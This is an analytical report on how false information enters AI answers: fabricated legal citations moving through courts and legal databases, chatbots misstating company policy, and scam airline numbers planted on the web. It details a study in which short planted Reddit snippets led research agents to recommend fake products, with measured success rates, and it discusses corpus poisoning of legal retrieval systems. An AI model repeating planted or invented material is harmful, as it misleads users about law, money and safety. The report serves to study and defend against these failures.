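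A doctor who suspected that poisoned data had caused a chatbot's wrong answer would struggle to prove it. The same question can get a different answer the next day, because the model's output is partly random, the web pages it uses change, and the company may have replaced the model. Even with a saved copy of the answer, the doctor would still need to know whether the model got it from training data or a fetched page, or made it up.

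A hospital that runs its own assistant can check for poisoning more easily, because it can store each answer with the model version and the documents the assistant retrieved, then compare the answers with patients' records. But a small increase in harmful answers is hard to detect. If poisoning raised the rate from 5% to 10%, clinicians would have to judge more than 400 answers from the poisoned model, and as many from a clean one, to have a good chance of noticing the difference. Most hospitals don't have a clean copy of the model to use for this comparison.

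## Legal research

AI tools seem to make up most of the nonexistent court cases that lawyers and litigants submit, rather than repeat them from a false source as chatbots first did with bixonimania. But a made-up case can later become a false source itself, because filings become part of the court record, judges quote them in opinions, and publishers add those opinions to the databases that lawyers and AI tools search.

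### How a model makes up a case

An American case citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and first page in a *reporter* (a series of published court decisions), and the year. *Brown v. Brown*, 264 Ga. 48 (1994), refers to a case starting on page 48 of volume 264 of the Georgia Reports, but no such case exists. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals lists it with 11 other invented cases from one divorce lawyer's filings. The court suspected that the lawyer had used AI.

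Parts of these citations are realistic. Eight of the 12 cases have the same surname on both sides, as divorce cases usually do. The volume numbers also fit the years. The invented *Christie v. Christie* is cited to volume 277 and dated 2003, the same volume and year as *Jones v. State*, a real case that the same lawyer cited. The invented *In the Interest of J. M. B.* shares volume 296 and the year 2015 with the real *Reynolds v. Reynolds*.

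A model can learn these patterns because they recur in thousands of documents. After "277 Ga." and a page number, it gives "2003" a high probability. But perhaps only a few documents connect a particular couple with a particular page, so the page number is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. The model produces a likely number anyway, and if the user asks to read the case, it can write an opinion the same way.

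Sometimes the volume and page numbers in a citation belong to a different case. One ChatGPT model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* is on that page. The example comes from *Who Checks the Citations?*, in which Princeton researchers gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted each as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the numbers. The share of false citations was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The study didn't test newer models, so it doesn't show how often current ones give false citations.

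Poisoned data is a poor explanation for these results. Invented citations were rare in court filings before chatbots, so the text used to train GPT-3.5 can't have contained nearly enough of them to account for a quarter of its citations. A planted case would also tend to appear under the same name and number in unrelated filings. Checking for such repeats would be useful, but judges often don't identify the invented citations. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, found 111 Canadian decisions that mentioned invented cases, and the judge didn't identify the citations in 54 of them.

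A fictitious case cited by a British prosecutor may be an exception. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. The AI may have drawn on a false page, but it could just as well have made up the case.

### What the best-known count measures

Most figures on the scale of the problem come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 because he found little data on the subject. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total on 23 November 2026 as 2,334.

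The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth quarter so far. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinated citations a major problem. For comparison, US federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

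Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* counted 2,203 matters in a public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026, which leaves 939 from earlier years. If both figures describe the same list, Charlotin added more than 200 older decisions during 2026, almost a third of the December total. The third quarter is only 19% below the first, so additions on that scale could erase the difference. The fourth-quarter drop looks more substantial, because at the pace up to 23 November the quarter would end with about 200 cases.

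The database also lags behind the technology, since a judge may write about a citation months after someone files it. A decline could partly reflect judges mentioning a familiar error less often. Still, Charlotin's explanation is plausible, because the models people used in 2026 were generally better than those in the Princeton study.

Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He makes a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. He counts each decision once, however many invented cases it involves, and his count misses fakes that nobody noticed. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

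The count includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished, though people often assume otherwise. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, analysed an October copy of the database and found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves. Of the 587 that involved lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction. The others included warnings and orders to explain an error.

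The database doesn't show whether the false cases came from a source, either. Only 117 of those 587 entries name an AI tool. About half of the 117 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In the rest, the court either inferred that someone had used AI or didn't identify the tool. Without knowing the tool, the prompt and any documents the tool retrieved, an investigator can't rule out a false source in a particular case.

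### How *Varghese* got into the databases

The best-documented invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers argued that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. Their main authority was *Varghese*, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered them to produce the decision. They filed what appeared to be an excerpt, but ChatGPT had also invented its quotations and the cases it cited.

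Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on 22 June 2023. He attached the text of *Varghese* to his opinion to show what the lawyers had submitted, and added a watermark to warn readers not to cite or quote it as legal authority.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes what happened when the opinion reached Westlaw and Lexis, the two major legal research platforms in the United States. Both loaded the full text of *Varghese* and turned its citations into links to other fake cases. The librarian who wrote the account emailed contacts at the companies the next morning. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image of the fake case and added disclaimers. Readers could still see what the lawyers had filed, but the words were no longer searchable.

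The contamination was accidental. Castel wanted to expose the fake, and the publishers loaded the opinion as they would any other. The watermark was meant for human readers and may not have survived the conversion from PDF to text. The platforms' changes also couldn't affect copies elsewhere, such as the copy of the *Mata v. Avianca* opinion on the website of the federal court in Connecticut.

By June 2026, both publishers were flagging such opinions. Westlaw added an editor's note near the top, usually within a day or two, saying that the document discussed unverified citations, probably from AI tools that a party or lawyer had used. It kept the citations in the text but didn't link them. Lexis had used a warning since 2023 and was introducing a new one, with a pink triangle and a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". It also planned to let readers jump to the first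 suspect citation and see what was wrong with it.

Links had been a continuing problem on both platforms because an invented case sometimes linked to the real case with the same volume and page, as could happen with *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. A working link makes a fake citation look genuine to anyone who doesn't click on it. The new Lexis system is supposed to prevent this by not linking suspect citations, and UNC Law Library expected Westlaw to do something similar.

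Some opinions with invented cases probably still have no warning. On 5 June 2026, Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, while Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US cases at the start of that month. Some of the gap may come from different definitions or from decisions that the platforms don't carry. New opinions can also appear before editors have reviewed them. An early Lexis copy of the Georgia divorce appeal, which lists 12 invented cases, has a notice that editors had not yet reviewed the text but no warning about fake citations.

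### When judges rely on false authority

The judge in the Georgia divorce based a ruling on two fake cases, whereas the judge in the New York case named a fake case to reject it.

Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before announcing the lawsuit by public notice. In response, the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited two cases that don't exist. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), Lynch also prepared the order, which Judge Yolanda Parker-Smith signed in May 2024. It denied the request and relied on the same two cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders.

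Shahid pointed out the fakes on appeal. Lynch ignored the point in a brief whose 15 citations included 11 more invented or irrelevant cases. In June 2025 the appeals court threw out the order, which had stood for 13 months, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. Watkins made no finding about who had put the fake cases in the order.

Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports that a Georgia appeals court criticised a trial court's order in June 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers had drafted the order, which relied on at least one hallucinated case. A month earlier, the state's supreme court had sanctioned a lawyer for preparing a similar order.

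Errors can also start in a judge's own office. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Above the Law reports that the cases cited in the opinion seem to be real, but some of the quotations do not appear in them. The opinion also listed a New Jersey decision as a New York one and attributed two statements to CorMedix that nobody had accused the company of making.

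Neals withdrew the opinion in July after a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to him about the errors. The opinion was only a few weeks old, but shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited it as persuasive precedent. The misquotations may not have affected the part the shareholders relied on, since the legal conclusions weren't necessarily wrong.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. A clerk for another federal judge, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had used Perplexity to help draft an opinion that mentioned parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case.

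Copies of an opinion can remain after a judge withdraws it. Wingate told the Senate that the court clerk's office would keep a copy of his faulty order, and that someone had already attached it to a motion as an exhibit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* records that Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges to put their original orders back on the docket to preserve a transparent history. There is a good case for that, because the public should be able to see a judge's mistakes. But any faulty order left on the docket needs a clear warning that both people and software can read.

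Westlaw's standard note would be misleading for opinions like these, because it attributes the false citations to a party or lawyer and tells readers not to attribute them to the court. In Neals's case, the false citations came from the court's staff.

### From a filing back to an AI answer

A fabricated case could in principle go all the way from a chatbot to a filing, an opinion, a database and then another chatbot. Only part of that route is documented:

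| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model invents a case and someone files it | Well documented |
| A judge names the case in an opinion, usually to criticise it | Well documented |
| A judge relies on the case | Documented in a few rulings, including the Georgia divorce |
| A legal database carries the false text | Documented for *Varghese* |
| Other litigants cite an opinion with false material | Documented for the CorMedix opinion |
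| An AI research tool retrieves an invented case and presents it as real | Conjecture |
| A model learns an invented case in training and repeats it | Conjecture |

Retrieval seems the more likely way for invented cases in court opinions to get back into AI answers. Many retrieval tools split long documents into passages and give the model only the ones that match the question. If the warning is at the top of an opinion and the invented case is on page nine, the model might receive the case without the warning. Removing links doesn't prevent this, because the model still receives the text of the citation. A publisher could solve much of the problem by attaching the warning to every passage or leaving suspect passages out of the search.

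A model is less likely to learn one particular fake case in training. Court opinions are public, so developers could easily collect them, but an obscure invented case may appear in only two or three documents. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to plant a false claim by fine-tuning. Many documents that mention an invented case also describe it as fake. A model trained on several years of articles about *Varghese* would probably learn that the case is a famous fabrication.

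False statements of law may spread more easily than the fake cases cited for them, because they can be repeated without the citation that would expose them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case described by Vaquill, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge said this was not a correction. If another document repeated such a statement, a search for the fake case's name would not find it.

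Academic publishing has a partly similar problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of false references in computational linguistics papers, found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, Google's academic search engine. Researchers can copy such an entry in good faith, so the study treats contaminated databases as one source of false references. Legal publishers are better placed to catch false citations because they employ editors and can check each citation against their own collection of cases.

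### What happened to *Varghese* afterwards

In *Ghosts at the Gate*, Frohock argues that invented cases could gain respect through repetition. She compares this to Agloe, New York, a made-up settlement that mapmakers added to a map to catch anyone who copied it. A real place of that name later appeared. Similarly, if enough judges accepted an invented rule, their rulings could become real authority for it.

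So far, the history of *Varghese* suggests that publishing a fake case in a widely read opinion is not enough to make people rely on it. By June 2026, other courts had cited Castel's real opinion 289 times according to Lexis, or 265 according to Westlaw. If that exposure were enough, *Varghese* should have been the case most likely to catch on, but UNC Law Library found only one other court opinion that cited it, a 2026 federal appeals decision that disciplined a lawyer and used the case as an example of the danger. Neither platform links to the case.

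But *Varghese* is also the invented case that lawyers are most likely to recognise. Few would notice *Brown v. Brown*, and a search for later uses of the other invented Georgia cases would be a better test of Frohock's argument. The figures for *Varghese* cover only citations in court opinions, not those in briefs, contracts, letters or chatbot answers. They are good evidence that judges haven't adopted this fake, but weak evidence about whether AI tools repeat less famous ones.

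### Deliberate poisoning

There seems to be no documented case of anyone deliberately planting false law to mislead an AI tool. Lynch and the lawyers in the New York case wanted to persuade a judge, so the fake cases they added to the record were accidental contamination. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because courts rarely investigate where an AI tool got a false case.

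*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) tested corpus poisoning in the laboratory on a set of Australian legal questions and answers, using false legal text written by a GPT model. The researchers joined the false text to the question it was meant to answer, so that the planted document would closely match the search and be retrieved.

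Planting a fake precedent would be risky. A litigant could get one into the court record just by filing it, but the other side would have a strong reason to look it up. False explanations of the law on ordinary websites would be easier to plant and harder to detect. For example, a landlord could publish pages that understate tenants' rights, and a chatbot might repeat them to a tenant who then moves out without objecting. No judge would see the chatbot's answer, so it wouldn't appear in Charlotin's database.

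## Customer support and product advice

A traveller who needs to change a flight can ask the airline's own support bot or a public assistant such as Perplexity. The airline's bot normally answers from documents that the airline controls, so an outsider can't easily plant a false answer there. A public assistant searches the open web, where scammers post fake support numbers. In most of the best-known errors, either a company's bot misstated the company's own policy or a public assistant repeated false information that outsiders had planted.

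### A company's own bot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and applied for the refund within a week, but didn't get it. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

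The decision doesn't establish that this was a case of AI hallucination, though people often cite it as one. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company bots still gave replies that staff had written in advance. The chatbot gave a precise 90-day limit and pointed to a refund form, which could easily have been a scripted reply that somebody got wrong or forgot to update. In that case, the error would be accidental contamination, because the false rule was in the airline's own material.

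Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a similar problem in April 2025. Its support bot told users that each subscription covered only one device. The company had no such policy, and its co-founder Michael Truell publicly blamed an incorrect reply from the bot. The bot appears to have invented the policy, though it could have given the same answer by misreading a real document about login security.

The evidence is better for Aesthetify, a German cosmetic-treatment clinic, because its chatbot's errors led to a court case. In April 2025 the bot wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the clinic's two managing directors, who are doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In two other replies it gave them specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, published the judgment. According to it, both sides agreed that the clinic's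 web pages and help texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications.

The clinic had previously advertised that other doctors on its staff were specialist plastic surgeons, so the bot may have applied a true statement to the wrong people. All three questions also asked either "are they specialists?" or "which specialist title do they have?", which invites a false yes. Better documents wouldn't have helped much, because the documents were already correct. The clinic told the bot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that suppresses the German word for "specialist". That stops the error, but presumably also stops the bot from correctly describing the doctors who do hold the title.

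None of these three cases shows signs of tampering. Outsiders do plant false help articles, but the known examples are on the public web. *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs*, a July 2025 analysis by the security company ZeroFox, lists fake contact details on intercom.help, where many companies host their help pages, and in a knowledge base run on Zoho's help-desk software. A support bot that uses only its own company's articles would not retrieve these pages, but one that also searches the web might.

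Support tickets are a more direct way to plant false information, because any customer can write one. Suppose a manufacturer lets its bot search old tickets, and a customer writes, "Your agent confirmed that water damage is covered for 24 months." The bot could later retrieve that sentence and repeat it to somebody else. If the company fine-tunes its bot on past conversations, the sentence could also end up in the training data. A company can avoid most of this risk by using only the replies its agents wrote, although agents make mistakes too.

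### Fake airline phone numbers

In December 2025, Aurascape reported that scammers were planting fake airline phone numbers where AI assistants would find them. They uploaded PDFs and web pages to hacked government and university sites, and also used popular WordPress blogs. They filled video descriptions on YouTube and reviews on Yelp, where anyone can post, with airline names and scam numbers. Much of the text was written as questions and answers, which a model can easily quote.

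Gizmodo reports that in Aurascape's tests, Perplexity gave a scam phone number for Emirates reservations. It gave the same number in response to a question about booking a British Airways flight. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave several fake Emirates numbers along with booking instructions.

These answers are unlikely to be fabrications, because a model that makes up a phone number has almost no chance of producing a scammer's number, let alone giving the same one for two airlines. But a wrong number alone isn't evidence of poisoning. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a marketing agency's tests, and many of those wrong numbers could be out of date or invented.

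Aurascape sells AI security products, and it advises companies to monitor which AI tools their employees use, which its software helps them do. Its belief that this was the first real campaign of its kind also looks doubtful, because ZeroFox had described much the same methods five months earlier. ZeroFox had found dozens of PDFs with fake contact details that someone had uploaded within 24 hours to a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025) described more than 150 fake support pages for 14 airlines. ZeroFox and Woodard's employer, CYJAX, also sell security services, but the pattern is more credible because several companies found it.

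It is less clear that the scammers were targeting AI. ZeroFox calls most of the methods classic search-engine spam, and fraudsters were planting fake support numbers in search results long before chatbots. Aurascape infers that AI was the target partly from the pages' question-and-answer format, but that format also helps a page rank in ordinary search. Some of these pages may therefore have contaminated AI answers by accident.

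Some callers lost money. The OECD's August 2025 incident record, *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers*, mentions financial losses and unauthorised charges. TechNadu's *Google AI Scam* names one victim, the real estate executive Alex Rivlin, who called a number from Google's AI results that supposedly belonged to the cruise line Royal Caribbean. Aurascape's announcement names no victims, and there seems to be no reliable count. Victims would probably report card fraud to their bank, which has no reason to ask where they found the phone number.

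The companies have fixed some examples. Google removed those flagged by The Washington Post, according to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. OpenAI said some pages with the fake number had gone offline but its systems could take time to reflect this, so an assistant may keep giving out a scam number after its source has disappeared. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity for the Emirates number in December, it declined to give one, even when pressed, and recommended the airline's website. This response is safe but gives a stranded passenger little help. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) shows that the problem persisted in March.

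### Thirteen words on one page

Scam phone numbers show that planted text can reach an answer, but not how often it does. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured this under controlled conditions in a study of deep-research agents. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The topics included antivirus software, dating apps, how to cancel a Comcast internet contract and Amazon's customer service number. All three agents searched Google and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write their reports.

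Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept appearing because, even when an agent runs dozens of searches for one question, they all go to the same search engine and concern the same narrow subject. A few discussions about cancelling Comcast, for example, are relevant to almost any wording of the question. STORM retrieved 48 user-generated pages that each appeared for at least two of the 33 Comcast questions. It found only one such page for weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominated the results.

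The researchers then invented a product for each topic and wrote about 13 words promoting it. When an agent's search returned a chosen page, usually a Reddit thread, their software added the words to the short preview that search engines show under a link. They didn't post anything on the live web. One added sentence recommended a fictitious service called CancelEase for cancelling Xfinity, Comcast's internet service. STORM's report without this sentence described the official process, but the report with it mentioned that some customers had turned to CancelEase. A scammer could use such a service to collect fees or passwords.

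The chance that a report names the fake product is the product of two others:

P(named) = P(page retrieved) × P(named, given that the page was retrieved)

For STORM, this is 0.762 × 0.486, or about 37%. The table gives results for one altered page per topic, except in the last column, which comes from a harder test. In that test, the researchers altered three pages per topic, and the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end.

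| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the product after retrieving the page | Named the product, all runs | Named the product, whole threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

According to the study's summary, agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and named the product in 38% to 51% of reports. The second range covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the page. Over all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-generated page that had come up most often in earlier runs, so the retrieval rates don't show that 13 words made a page easier to find.

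Their main test also gives the attacker a significant advantage, because the planted words always appear in the preview. On the real web, the search engine chooses which part of a thread to show and may leave out a new comment. The test with whole threads avoids this assumption, and the fake product still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. That range is probably the better estimate of the danger to these agents, although it assumes that moderators leave the comments up and that the attacker can post on three well-chosen pages.

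Success also depended on the product. STORM recommended a fictitious roadside-assistance company every time it retrieved the altered page, but never a fictitious cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that the model is less likely to accept an unknown currency. Slightly longer planted text worked better on two of the agents. When Co-STORM retrieved the page for the Comcast questions, the product appeared in 15% of its reports with eight planted words and in all of them with 21.

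In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman, one of the researchers, says that a snippet is particularly convincing to a model if it closely resembles the question. This would also explain why a PDF headed "Emirates Reservations Phone Number" works so well. But the experiment varied the length of the planted text, not its resemblance to the question, so this is still a hypothesis.

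Zhang adds that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. ZeroFox, by contrast, believes that scammers use government and university sites because Gemini and Copilot give those domains more weight. Neither has published a direct test, such as planting the same text on both kinds of site. If Zhang is right, scammers could get similar results by writing a comment, which takes less effort than hacking a university site.

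Moderators reported that peptide sellers were using Reddit to influence AI answers (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026). The Cornell team then added a test with 460 questions about supplements, in which Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The rate was lower mainly because the questions were more varied, so the agent retrieved an altered page only 21.5% of the time.

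The team couldn't test commercial products without posting false text on the live web, but it did count the sources they cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, including 19 to a single YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity. For OpenAI's Deep Research, it made up 0.4%, or three citations out of 748. The method may also work less often on newer models than on GPT-4o-mini. The results show that it works on a common design, but not how often it would work on the assistants most people use.

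The topics weren't typical either, since the researchers chose ones where they expected agents to rely on user-generated content and where manipulation could be profitable. This is reasonable for a study of product advice, but it would be a mistake to apply the percentages to all questions.

Still, this is probably much easier for an attacker than changing a model's preferences through training, since instruction tuning of larger models removed most of the planted bias between carmakers.

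### What blocking and detection achieved

Blocking eight user-generated sites, including Reddit and YouTube, stops an attack through those sites. The researchers conclude that blocking them also makes reports worse, but Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. With the sites blocked, Co-STORM used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search for replacements.

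That score may not capture what users would lose from blocking. A language model graded qualities such as coverage and relevance, and the researchers note that its marks mostly reflect how well the agent writes up whatever it finds. Someone asking how to cancel Comcast might care more about other customers' experiences than about a well-organised summary. The experiment doesn't show whether blocking removes much useful advice, so the case against blocking is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies.

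Simple anomaly detection did badly. One common filter looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, because some attacks use garbled strings. The planted sentences were more fluent than real Reddit posts, so this filter would tend to remove genuine comments and keep the fake ones. The researchers reversed the scoring to treat fluent text as suspicious and tested three versions of the filter. The best version ranked a poisoned snippet as more suspicious than a clean one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

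They also compared finished reports. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. The clean reports answered differently worded questions, so they would be expected to differ more, but the result does show that one planted recommendation barely changes a report's overall content. A defender wouldn't normally have a clean copy to compare against. None of these filters checked whether the recommended product existed, which is a different kind of defence.

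### Telling live search from training

A short delay between a page's publication and a chatbot's answer suggests that the chatbot found the page through live search. The delay was short for both bixonimania and Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account that his hoax article took 20 minutes to write and that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled.

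The false answers appeared within a day, much too soon for training to have caused them, although Schneier introduces the hoax as proof that a website is all it takes to poison AI training data. Germain also noticed that the answers sometimes said the story might be a joke, and that they did so less often for a while after he added "this is not satire" to the article. That edit would not have changed the answers if the model had learned the story in training.

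The rabies hoax about Donald Trump is a similar case. AdNews quotes one of the Reddit posts behind it, which gives 7 June 2026 as the date of death. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* is dated 25 June, so DuckDuckGo's search assistant had repeated the claim within 18 days of the supposed death. That is probably too soon for the claim to have come from training data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* also records that the answer cited a false article from an outlet called WKNA49, along with an unrelated ABC News report. Citing an article that contains the claim is much stronger evidence of live search than the short delay.

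The OECD's AI-written summary gives the cause as "poisoned training or input data", without specifying which. The repair depends on the answer, because blocking the article would not have been enough if the model had learned the story in training. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its assistant, and fixed the result.

Later answers are harder to trace, as they were with bixonimania. The hot-dog article has been online long enough for newer models to have learned it, probably along with the news coverage that exposed it. Models could also learn a scam phone number that stays online for years without news coverage exposing it. Meta's Llama model was able to give a real company's phone number from an obscure press release, so a model might learn a fake one too.

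Asking again with web search turned off would help show whether a model has learned the number. Taking the page down is a slower test, because the assistant may keep using an old copy for a while.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer

Courts have so far held companies responsible for what their own AI products tell the public, mostly in cases that look like fabrication:

| Company and date | False statement | Result | Likely origin |
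|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, February 2024 | Customers can claim a bereavement fare after travel | Paid C$812.02 | Unclear |
| Aesthetify, 12 May 2026 | The clinic's directors are medical specialists | Court order to stop, plus €260 in costs for the warning letter | Fabrication |
| Google, 28 May 2026 | A publisher runs subscription scams | Preliminary order to stop | Fabrication |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that a chatbot is part of the company's website. Aesthetify argued that its bot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic responsible anyway, partly because the clinic had fixed the bot so easily. DLA Piper's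 *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites the two decisions as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's site.

The case against Google goes further because the false statement was about another business. In January 2026, searches combining the name of a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam" produced AI Overviews that said the shop was known for dubious practices. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a similar summary was still appearing eight days later. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

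German courts normally treat a search engine as a go-between, which has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges didn't extend this protection to AI Overviews. They found that Google's summary put the results into its own words and structure and, more importantly, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher. The AI had apparently attached accurate warnings about other firms to the wrong company, much as Aesthetify's bot may have done with the specialist title.

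All three companies argued in some form that people could have checked the answer elsewhere, and all three lost. Google repeated the argument after the ruling, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That seems premature, because the Munich order is preliminary and Aesthetify can take its case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview, but PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that the court dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

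None of these rulings covers a planted scam phone number. The Munich judges ruled as they did partly because the publisher had nobody else to sue, since no website had made the false claims. A website did publish the fake Emirates number, so Google could argue that its summary merely repeated it. The judges' point about Google's own wording might still apply, especially if the summary calls the number "official". But the Munich case protected a company's reputation, and a customer who lost money would need a different legal claim. Moffatt won partly because Air Canada owed him a duty of care as its customer, and it isn't clear that a search company owes the same duty to everyone who asks it for a phone number.

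## What retrieval grounding can correct

Web search can let a scam phone number into an answer, but it is also one of the main remedies for fabrication. A model that doesn't know a drug's maximum dose, or has learned a false one, can still answer correctly if the search finds a page with the right figure and the model uses that figure, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

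### From the question to the answer

Suppose a user asks a medical assistant, "How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in a day?" The usual limit is 4 grams. A product with retrieval grounding searches for documents, ranks them and selects the best few, often about five. It may cut these down to short passages. The model then reads them and writes its answer.

The search can work in two ways. A keyword search looks for documents that share words with the question, such as "paracetamol" and "adult". A dense search converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's, so it can also find pages that use the American name, acetaminophen.

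Each step can introduce an error even if every document is accurate. The search may rank a page about children's doses first, or the selected passage may leave out a warning about liver disease. The model may also misread a table. In the last step, it may not copy the figure on the page, because what it learned in training still influences every token.

### One dose question, four cases

Suppose that some sources give a false limit of 6 grams. The model may have learned either figure, and the product may retrieve either one:

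| | Retrieved page gives 4 grams | Retrieved page gives 6 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Model learned 4 grams | Probably right, unless the model misreads the page | Wrong if the model follows the page |
| Model learned 6 grams | Right if the model follows the page | Almost certainly wrong |

A model that always follows the retrieved page corrects its own errors but repeats the page's. This is better than always relying on its training if pages are wrong less often than the model is. That is probably true for obscure facts, which models often fabricate, and for a carefully maintained collection. It may not be true when the model looks up a well-known dose on a random website.

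The same false page can also cause both errors, if it was in the training data and still turns up in searches. The retrieved text then agrees with what the model learned in training, so there is no conflict to make the model less confident. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination.

If the search finds nothing useful, the model has only its training to rely on, so it would either give whichever figure it had learned or decline to answer.

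### Errors from accurate documents

The best evidence on how grounded tools perform without an attacker comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured the 17% to 33% error rates that people still quote for legal research tools. They tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May.

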